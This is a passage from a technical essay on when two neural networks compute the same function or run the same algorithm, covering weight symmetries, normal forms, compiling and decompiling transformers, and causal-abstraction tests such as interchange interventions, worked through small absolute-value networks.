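Training rarely produces the round numbers of these examples. It might produce something like

```
1.02·ReLU(0.98x) + 0.997·ReLU(−1.003x)
```

This network returns 0.9996 for the input 1, so it is not extensionally equal to |x|, and no rule that preserves outputs can turn it into |x|. If the engineer rounds the result to the nearest integer, the network becomes correct on every integer from −1000 to 1000. Proving this requires showing that the error stays below 0.5, and simplifying the two expressions would not establish that inequality.

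Reduction also doesn't turn a network's weights into a readable specification. It replaces the name mergeSort with its code and 2 + 2 with 4, but it never replaces 4 with 2 + 2, or a matrix of weights with "attend to the largest integer", and a readable specification consists mostly of such names. Even when engineers know exactly how two versions of a computation are related, they usually need a theorem to prove it. For example, TorchLean includes a specification of FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks, and George and colleagues use equality theorems to relate it to the ordinary attention formula.

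A finite domain does offer one common form, the table of outputs, but computing it means running both networks on every input.

### Swapping, rescaling and changing signs

Users of Lean cannot add their own rules to its definitional equality. *Notes on Lean*, an online introduction, illustrates this by building a second equality type from scratch. Its refl succeeds in exactly the same cases as the built-in one, because Lean's kernel alone determines when refl applies. To use rules for networks, an engineer can instead describe a network as a list of units, write a function that puts such lists into a standard form, and prove once that this function never changes the outputs. If the standard forms of two networks reduce to the same list, refl proves the lists equal, and the theorem then implies that the networks give the same outputs on every input. Definitional equality is useful in practice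 here because the checker only has to sort and do arithmetic.

The standard form depends on which rules the function applies. Sorting the units makes A and B equal. Rescaling removes another arbitrary difference. A unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 contributes 3·ReLU(2x), and one with weights 6 and 1 contributes ReLU(6x). Both are 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. In general, for any λ > 0,

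```
ReLU(λz)  =  λ·ReLU(z)
```

so the function can scale every unit until its input weight is 1 or −1 and put the rest into the output weight. The two units above both become 6·ReLU(x). (In floating-point arithmetic, rescaling by 3 can change how a result is rounded, so the theorem holds only for exact numbers.)

Neither rule makes A equal to C, which has one unit and a skip connection. The identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does:

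```
C(x)  =  2·ReLU(x) − x
      =  2·ReLU(x) − (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))
      =  ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
      =  A(x)
```

If the identity were used as a computation rule that replaces x by ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the computation would never finish, because the new expression contains x again. But the same identity justifies replacing ReLU(−x) by ReLU(x) − x. This rule always terminates when applied only to units with a negative input weight, and it then turns A into C.

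Merging is another rule that looks harmless. Two units with the same input weight and bias always have the same value, so one can replace them by a single unit and add their output weights. Take the lookup network that stores |k| for every integer k from −1000 to 1000. It has many duplicate units, and after merging, the output weight of ReLU(x − j) is

```
|j + 1| − 2·|j| + |j − 1|
```

for every j from −999 to 999. This is 2 for j = 0 and 0 for all the others. Four more units remain at the ends of the range. Two of them are never on for inputs between −1000 and 1000 and two are never off, and the latter add up to −x. The 6,000-unit lookup table has become 2·ReLU(x) − x, which is C.

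| Rules admitted | Networks that become equal |
|---|---|
| Swapping | A, B |
| Swapping, rescaling, changing signs | A, B, C |
| The same, plus merging and removing units that never switch between −1000 and 1000 | A, B, C, D, the lookup network |

Which rules to allow depends on what the specification requires. If it requires a separate unit for the negative part, swapping and rescaling are acceptable, but the sign rule is not, because it removes that unit. If it forbids lookup tables, merging is unacceptable, at least before checking for a table. If only the outputs matter, every valid rule is acceptable.

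For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a few rules are enough to decide extensional equality on the real numbers. The graph of such a network with one input is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. The positions of the kinks, the change of slope at each, and the line on any one piece determine the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the analogous description for several inputs. The function |x| has one kink, at 0, where the slope changes by 2. D has a second kink at 1000. The method can miss an agreement that holds only on the integers. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) are equal at every integer but have kinks in different places.

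### Sussmann's theorem

For one class of networks, the function determines the weights almost completely. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With one input and h units, such a network computes

```
f(x)  =  d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h·tanh(b_h·x + c_h)
```

The theorem covers networks without redundant units, called irreducible, which satisfy three conditions:

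- No output weight a is 0.
- No input weight b is 0, since such a unit would be constant.
- No two units have the same pair (b, c), or pairs that differ only in sign.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to swapping units and flipping signs. Flipping a unit's sign means negating a, b and c together, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with three units therefore has 48 equivalent versions (six orders of the units times eight choices of sign).

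The proof uses the fact that tanh units whose input weights and biases differ by more than a sign are linearly independent, which means that no combination of them, even together with a constant, is zero everywhere unless all its coefficients are 0. We subtract one network from the other and combine each unit of the first with a unit of the second that has the same b and c up to sign, if there is one. The result is zero everywhere, so every coefficient in it must be 0. A unit without a partner would keep its nonzero output weight, so every unit has a partner, and the output weights within each pair cancel.

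Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that agreement on any open region, rather than on all inputs, is enough for the theorem, because tanh is analytic. For a network with one input, an interval of any length is enough.

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, turns the theorem into an algorithm that also handles redundant units. It removes or merges these, flips signs until all remaining input weights are positive, and sorts the units. For example,

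```
5·tanh(2x + 1) + 3·tanh(−2x − 1) + 0·tanh(7x)   ⇒   2·tanh(2x + 1)
```

Two networks of this kind are extensionally equal exactly when the algorithm returns the same weights for both. These weights are therefore a normal form, and comparing them is enough to prove whether the two networks behave the same way.

This is consistent with the general point that equal outputs can come from different computations. A and C use ReLU, and ReLU units satisfy identities that tanh units do not. A network that stores a customer's telephone number in a unit with output weight 0 breaks the first condition. A lookup table or a deeper network can also compute the same function as a small tanh network, but the theorem compares only networks with one hidden layer. Using the theorem to check a specification would require stating the specification as a tanh network too. That is impossible for |x|, because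 it has a corner at 0 and every sum of tanh units is smooth.

Tests on finitely many inputs don't satisfy the theorem's assumption either, however many there are. Approximate agreement also doesn't guarantee similar weights. For example, the network k·tanh(x + 1/k²) − k·tanh(x) approaches the zero function as k grows, while its output weights grow without limit. However, Bioli and colleagues prove that if a sequence of networks approaches the function of an irreducible network with the same number of units, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. This makes it more reasonable to draw conclusions about weights from a very close match, although the result doesn't establish how close the match must be.

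In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. As *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) explains, the proof recovers the architecture and weights from the singularities that appear when the function is extended to complex numbers. It assumes further conditions that exclude special weights.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

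For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, almost every choice of weights is unique up to swapping and rescaling. A is an exception because its two units have their kink at the same place. With more layers, the function can determine much less. Consider

```
ReLU(ReLU(x − t) − (1 − t))
```

For every t up to 1, this equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner unit has a kink at t, but the outer unit stays off until x = 1. Changing t within this range therefore leaves every output the same, and neither swapping nor rescaling accounts for this freedom. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call it a hidden symmetry. They prove that every architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input has some weights without hidden symmetries. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, the probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as depth increased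 and rose towards 1 as width and input dimension increased.

Examining a network's layers separately can miss some ways to change its weights without changing its function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, up to swapping and rescaling, but the function of the whole network does not. For typical weights in certain networks with two hidden layers, they describe every set of weights that gives the same function, which leads to a fast test of whether two such networks compute the same function.

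*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that one can decide in polynomial time whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. For any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more, the problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. A fast algorithm that gave the same normal form to all networks that compute the same function would solve this problem quickly. Such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for these deeper networks, because it would imply that P = NP.

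### A complete set of rules

One can still ask which rules are enough to connect any two ReLU networks with the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, answer this by translating networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

```
not x    =  1 − x
x or y   =  min(1, x + y)      =  1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
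x and y  =  max(0, x + y − 1)  =  ReLU(x + y − 1)
```

For inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 and integer weights, every ReLU network corresponds to a formula built from these. Take two networks from their paper:

```
N₁(x)  =  ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)
N₂(x)  =  ReLU(3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)
```

In this logic, "x and x" has the value ReLU(2x − 1), and four copies of x joined by "and" have the value ReLU(4x − 3). The formula for N₁ therefore joins a group of four copies to a group of two, while the formula for N₂ joins three groups of two. Both formulas contain six copies of x and differ only in their brackets, so one can be turned into the other because "and" is associative. Both networks compute max(0, 6x − 5), although N₁ has two units in its first hidden layer and N₂ has one.

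The main theorem states that two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic transform one network's formula into the other's. It applies only to networks in which every unit switches on and off somewhere, affects the next layer and duplicates no other unit in its layer. Rational and real weights need a few more axioms, for division and scaling. With the complete set of axioms, equality by rules coincides with extensional equality, so it cannot express any requirement on how a network computes.

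The rules also depend on the domain. The functions min(1, 2x) and x agree at 0 and 1 but not in between. Adding the axiom that "x or x" equals x makes them equal and turns the logic into ordinary Boolean logic. Zhang and Bölcskei give the corresponding axioms for evenly spaced grids of inputs, such as those of fixed-point arithmetic.

Knowing that a chain of steps exists does not provide a quick way to find it. Boolean logic has a set of one-way rules that always terminates and reaches the same normal form, up to the order of the terms, regardless of the sequence in which one applies the rules. Nobody knows such a set for the many-valued logic. A program can list all chains of steps from the first formula until it reaches the second, but this can take extremely long, and it never stops if the networks differ.

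### Compiling programs into weights

An engineer can avoid searching for a common form by starting from the specification and deriving the weights from it. RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this possible for transformers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that a RASP program works on two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and that its operations correspond roughly to layers. Some operations pair positions, as attention does. To reverse a string of length n, the program pairs each position i with position n − 1 − i and copies the token there. Other operations change each token separately, for example by exchanging a and b.

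*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The compiler encodes each pairing in an attention matrix and stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables. It can only approximate continuous functions, to an accuracy the user chooses. For programs without continuous functions, the network and the program agree exactly if the compiler is correct and the arithmetic is exact, and the engineer also knows what each part of the network does.

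Training a transformer on a task may produce a different network from compiling a program for it. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in their programs with that of trained transformers and found that the similarity varied, with only a partial match for reversal. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much larger embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) than trained ones. Researchers use compiled transformers mainly as test cases for interpretability tools. Compilation also requires someone to write the program first, so it can't be used for tasks such as recognising cats.

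### Extracting programs from weights

The reverse route is to start from a trained network and look for a program that does the same thing. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) explores training one model to translate another model's weights into RASP code, using pairs of programs and weights that Tracr generates. Ordinarily trained networks are harder to translate, because nobody designed them to correspond to a program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a 2023 approach by Friedman and colleagues, which constrains the transformer during training so that it converts directly into code.

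*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a hidden state from step to step. MIPS first represents the hidden states as integers, which turns the network into a finite state machine. It then searches for Boolean or integer formulas that describe how the state changes, and writes them as Python code. On a benchmark of 62 algorithmic tasks, MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. Because MIPS derives its programs from the network rather than from human code, it could in principle find algorithms that nobody has written down.

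Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extend extraction to small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method first translates the network into a version of RASP, assuming that a fixed linear map can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. They prove that the program has the same outputs as the network if the replacement is exact. But the program has a separate variable for every path through the layers, and its length grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer became one of 16,201,616 lines.

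The second step makes the program readable by removing every part that has little effect on the predictions and replacing trained matrices with simple ones where possible. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. For well-nested brackets up to depth four, the extracted program also compares counts, and it is the specification someone would write by hand. It allows a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed, another opening bracket if the difference is below four, and the end of the string if the counts are equal.

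These simplifications don't preserve outputs exactly. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of randomly drawn strings. Someone who needs more than sampled agreement can still use the short program as a candidate specification and try to prove that the network agrees with it.

The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, and nine of the fourteen formal languages, for which a transformer trained on short strings also worked on longer ones. It failed on the six tasks and languages where no transformer generalised this way. Huang and colleagues suggest that those transformers rely on entangled heuristics that don't correspond to a short program. But a failed extraction is weak evidence of that for any single network. The method recovered programs for nested brackets of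 depth two, four and twelve, but not three. The depth-three transformer had also generalised, but the replacement of its layer normalisation failed.

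## Matching a network's internal steps to an algorithm

A program can make the same predictions as a network without describing how the network arrives at them. To check the description as well, someone has to compare the program's intermediate values with what happens inside the network. The following algorithm for |x| computes the positive and negative parts separately and adds them:

```
P       =  max(x, 0)
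Q       =  max(−x, 0)
output  =  P + Q
```

Network A, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has one unit for each variable in the algorithm, but finding a variable's value in a unit does not show that the network uses it. A unit could hold P on every input and still not affect the output, because its output weight is 0. Researchers therefore change values inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

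### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

An alignment map is a rule that reads the variables of a proposed algorithm off a network's internal activations. For A, the obvious map takes the first unit's value as P and the second unit's value as Q. If the map is right, there are two ways to find P, and they give the same number:

```
read(run the network on x)  =  run the algorithm on x
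```

The equation must also hold when an experimenter sets a variable of the algorithm to some value and makes the corresponding change in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some alignment map, the two sides agree for every such intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory for neural networks and defines when a simpler account of a network is faithful to its weights.

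*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is in the network. The usual definition therefore also divides the network's components into separate groups, one for each variable and one for components that belong to no variable.

The standard experiment is an interchange intervention. It replaces part of the network's activations on one input, the base, with those from another input, the donor. Let the base be −2 and the donor 5, and take P from the donor:

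```
base −2:                     P = 0,  Q = 2,  output 2
donor 5:                     P = 5,  Q = 0,  output 5
P from donor, Q from base:   P = 5,  Q = 2,  output 7
```

The experimenter runs network A on −2, replaces the first unit's value with 5 and leaves the second unit at 2. The output is 7, as predicted. Network C, which is 2·ReLU(x) − x, has only one unit. If the experimenter replaces its value with 5 on the same input, the output is 2·5 − (−2) = 12.

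Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. If the tester uses every pair of integers from −100 to 100 as base and donor, A scores 100%, and C with its ReLU unit swapped scores about 25%. Even that 25% is not evidence for C, because C succeeds only when P is the same for both inputs and the swap changes nothing. If the tester used only negative integers, C would score 100%. Anyone reporting the score therefore has to describe the pairs and state how often a swap should have changed the output.

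Even a perfect score does not show how the network computes each variable. The 6,000-unit lookup network stores |k| for every integer k from −1000 to 1000. Its units for positive k can be mapped to P and its units for negative k to Q. With base −2 and donor 5, P contributes 5 and Q contributes 2, so the output is 7. The lookup network passes every such test on its domain because the algorithm does not specify how to compute max(x, 0). As with Pylyshyn's basic operations, only a step's inputs and outputs count. Someone who wants to exclude lookup tables has to write a more detailed algorithm or rule them out separately.

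### A second way to read network C

C failed because the experiment treated its ReLU unit as P and everything else as Q. If h is the unit's value and s is the value on the skip connection, then h = ReLU(x) and s = x. The difference h − s is 0 for positive x and −x for negative x, which is Q. C's output is 2h − s, or h + (h − s), so one can also read C as adding P and Q.

With this alignment map, taking P from the donor means setting h to 5 while keeping h − s at 2. The experimenter therefore has to set s to 3:

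```
h = 5,  s = 3:   2·5 − 3  =  7
```

The same calculation works for every base and donor, so C now scores 100% too. The negative part is the difference between two of C's components. The earlier verdict was that C does not compute it, because no single component holds it.

The values h = 5 and s = 3 never occur together on a real input, but neither do the values 5 and 2 in A's two units, since one of those units is always 0. Interchange interventions often create states that no input produces, so this cannot be a reason to accept A and reject C.

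The same ambiguity arises in reverse if the proposed algorithm is C's own formula, with H = max(x, 0), S = x and output 2H − S. In A, H can be read as the first unit and S as the first unit minus the second. Taking H from input 5 and S from input −2 then requires setting the units to 5 and 7, which gives an output of 12, matching the formula. If maps of this kind are acceptable, each network implements both algorithms.

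*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar case. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Another circuit compares only the first pair, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of it compares the second pair alone, but the result of that comparison can be worked out from the other two results, because the objects in the second pair match exactly when the first result agrees with the final answer. Many people would feel that this circuit does not run the natural algorithm, but under a suitable map it passes the same causal tests.

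### How many explanations one small network allows

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such ambiguity is by enumerating the explanations of very small networks. Its first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consists of logic gates that together compute XOR, and the gates can be combined in many ways. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both compute XOR but have different intermediate values.

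They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour. They ran every subset as its own network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, requiring each unit's interpretation to be consistent with those of the units that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

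One reason for the large number is that a unit's value is a real number, while a logic gate's is 0 or 1, so anyone matching the two has to choose a threshold above which the unit's value counts as 1. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.3 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With the threshold at 0.1 the unit computes "or", and at 0.6 it computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for groups of units that could hold its variables. They counted a mapping as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and, after leaving out redundant variants, found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

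When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The number of interpretations is an undercount because they examined only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

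Some conflicts between these explanations do not matter to a user. For example, if a network contains two copies of the same gate, the user may not care which copy an explanation refers to. But if a specification requires one algorithm for XOR and forbids another, and both score 100%, we cannot tell from the score whether the network meets the specification.

Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They consider it more promising to require that an explanation account for every component, including the ones it leaves out. A circuit that works alone may leave out components that affect the output when the whole network runs.

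Network D shows how such a requirement would work. It is A with an extra unit that subtracts ReLU(x − 1000). If the explanation is only P + Q, no variable corresponds to the extra unit. A tester can also swap in that unit's value from a donor run and check that the output stays the same. With donors from −1000 to 1000, the unit is always 0, so the explanation can leave it out on that domain. With the donor 2000, the unit's value is 1000, and swapping it into a run on −2 changes the output from 2 to −998, so the explanation is incomplete on the larger domain. This test does not settle the question about C, because both of C's stored values already appear in both explanations.

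### Different circuits in language models

Finding two different circuits also doesn't necessarily show that a model has two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, a model should produce D. The researchers grouped the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, tested each band separately, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they ran an automated search three times. The search goes through the connections between components one by one and removes those that barely affect the model's output. This produced 75 circuits.

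Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band. It would be natural to conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in several ways and found no reliable evidence for it:

- They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. This raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on that condition.
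- In the four larger models, connections selected in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- They took the activations at the final position from a prompt in one band and put them into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did at most 0.4 percentage points better.

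Repeating the search on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, although the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. Small differences in the input seem to determine which of many adequate circuits the search finds.

A common way of testing circuits hides this variety. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. In the largest model, the connections common to all conditions scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy under this method than when only the selected connections were kept. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the test restores connections that the search removed.

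To check that their methods could find a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Separate experiments had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the methods detected the difference in all six.

This makes a separate mechanism for rare words unlikely, at least at the level of connections between components. The study did not test for differences between word positions or inside a component, so these remain possible. Because the swaps at the final position replace everything there at once, they show only that later layers handle both kinds of prompt alike. Earlier layers could have produced those activations in different ways. Finding one circuit for a task does not rule out others, but an auditor who finds two should test each on the other's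 inputs before reporting two mechanisms.

### Alignment maps without restrictions

The map that rescued C involved one subtraction. With more complicated maps, an experimenter can make a network appear to run an algorithm unrelated to how the network works. For example, an absurd algorithm for |x| first records whether x is even, then returns |x| if the record is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Without interventions, the record is always correct, so the output is always |x|. If the base is −2 and the record is taken from the donor 5, the record is wrong and the output should be 0.

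No part of A computes whether x is even, but an alignment map can, because A's two units together determine x. When a swap makes the record wrong, the map can write x + ½ into one unit and −(x + ½) into the other, which makes the output 0. No real input produces such a pair, and different values of x give different pairs, so the map remains invertible. With this map, A passes every interchange test for the absurd algorithm.

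Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible quite generally. If the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task passes all interchange tests on every network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
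3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

As in the example, the second assumption lets the map recover the input and compute any variable from it, and the third lets the map write activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic. They acknowledge that the third can fail, because some architectures cannot produce every output.

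The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. When they used small neural networks as alignment maps, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. On the task of comparing two pairs, the accuracy for random networks was above 80%.

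Random networks do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover these results. A causal abstraction has to give the right output when nobody intervenes, so a tester should check that first and reject any network that fails. This would exclude the random networks, but not A with the absurd algorithm.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps. No linear map could match A to the absurd algorithm, because evenness is not a linear function of the two units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual method, distributed alignment search, which learns a set of perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The experimenter swaps the components along those directions, and training adjusts the directions until the outputs match the algorithm's. In effect, the method rotates the space so that each variable has its own axes.

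C matches the algorithm under the linear map P = h and Q = h − s, which is not a rotation, but it does not match under any rotation. Suppose that P lies along one direction in the plane of h and s. Swapping P between two negative inputs must leave the output unchanged, since P is 0 for both. But s differs between them, so either the direction has no s component or moving along it never changes the output. The original swap should give 7, but it gives 12 in the first case, where the direction is just h, and 2 in the second.

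| Maps allowed | Is P + Q a causal abstraction of A? | Of C? |
|---|---|---|
| One group of units per variable | yes | no |
| Rotations | yes | no |
| All invertible linear maps | yes | yes |

As with the choice of rewrite rules, the specification has to determine which row applies. If an engineer wants a separate unit for the negative part, the first row applies. If the engineer only wants to be able to control the negative part without disturbing the positive part, the third row is enough.

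Some evidence from trained networks favours simple maps. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare two pairs, an earlier search found no groups of units that matched the natural algorithm, but a rotation revealed it. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to 100% accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The complicated maps scored almost 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify why it should favour linear maps.

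Restricting the maps can also exclude variables that a network uses. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two. A tester who allows more complicated maps in order to catch such variables can end up finding variables that are not there.

Linear maps are not entirely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one direction in its activations controls the choice, with negative values for the singular and positive values for the plural. Now add a unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. It cannot affect the output on any input. But an alignment map can use a direction halfway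 between the two. Swapping along it copies the donor's sum of the two values and keeps the base's difference:

```
base, "the man":      gender −1,  number −0.5
donor, "the woman":   gender +1,  number −0.5
base after swap:      gender  0,  number +0.5
```

The model now prefers "are". Both subjects are singular and the model never uses the gender unit, yet the experiment seems to show that gender controls the verb's number. This happens because the map itself connects a value that distinguishes the inputs to a value that steers the output.

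Sutter and colleagues then found such a connection in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The effect was weaker and less consistent with the rotation alone. They also looked for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 is 91, but without the carry the answer would be 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of these problems, but rotations fail to find the carry in it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed. When they deleted the two dimensions it had found, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them for addition.

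Testers can therefore also delete what the map identifies and check whether the network can still do the task. C passes this check because its outputs are wrong without h or without s. The check is not conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted one. The result also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since Llama may store one in a form that this map cannot identify.

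### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares final outputs, even though the claim is about intermediate steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose to check the steps themselves. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that replaces a program's exact values with simpler descriptions. Their approach needs two maps for each step. One turns activations into the algorithm's values, and the other turns the algorithm's values back into activations. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

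| Axiom | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The values read after the network's first i steps, and the result of the algorithm's first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The values read after the network's step i, and the result of applying the algorithm's step i to the values read just before it |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output, and its output when the algorithm's first i steps replace its own |
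| Component replaceability | The network's output, and its output when only the algorithm's step i replaces its own |

Each pair must agree with a probability of at least 1 − ε on a random input, and a tester can estimate ε from a sample. The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of twenty steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain can be wrong on as many as 20%. Palumbo and colleagues note that some well-known studies checked components but not prefixes.

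They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, in the style of "(a or b) and (b or not c)". According to their explanation, the first part of the network identifies the clauses, and the second part tries different assignments of true and false to the variables, which is feasible because five variables have only 32 assignments. They report evidence that this explanation satisfies all four axioms.

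The axioms can expose an explanation that gives the right final answer through wrong intermediate values, but they do not distinguish A from C. In C, one can read P and Q as h and h − s, and write them back as h = P and s = P − Q. All four axioms then hold with no errors.

The axioms are also weaker than interchange interventions in one respect, since they never combine values from two inputs. The absurd algorithm satisfies all four of them on A. The reading map subtracts the second unit from the first to recover x, then computes whether x is even, and the map back does not use the record. Since the record is never made wrong, the axioms do not reveal that A does not use it. An interchange intervention would reveal this unless the map were as contrived as the one with x + ½. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms and the causal approach as complementary, and this example supports using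 both.

### Accepting several explanations

Researchers can also stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does, and other explanations may do this equally well.

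Geiger and colleagues take a similar position on the theorem about unrestricted maps. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object runs almost any program if its states can be described freely enough. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, since an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

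That standard excludes many contrived maps in practice. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its interchange intervention accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. (In their other experiments the maps worked on new test data, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why.) By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how a language model behaves on variants of a task. For example, one task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in another currency.

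The second reading of C does well by this standard. It holds for every integer, and it tells an engineer how to change the network. To make the output −3x for negative x, the engineer has to triple Q:

```
P + 3Q  =  h + 3(h − s)  =  4h − 3s
```

The formula gives both new weights for this edit, 4 and −3, whether or not C "really" computes the negative part.

Some specifications need more than that. The earlier network computes A(x) + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) although a rule forbids it to use z. The explanation P + Q predicts the output for every x and z, and lets an experimenter control both parts, but it omits the two units that use z. A tester can find them by swapping the components the explanation omits, one at a time. If z is 1 in the base and 4 in the donor, swapping the first unit raises the output by 3.

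## Deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm

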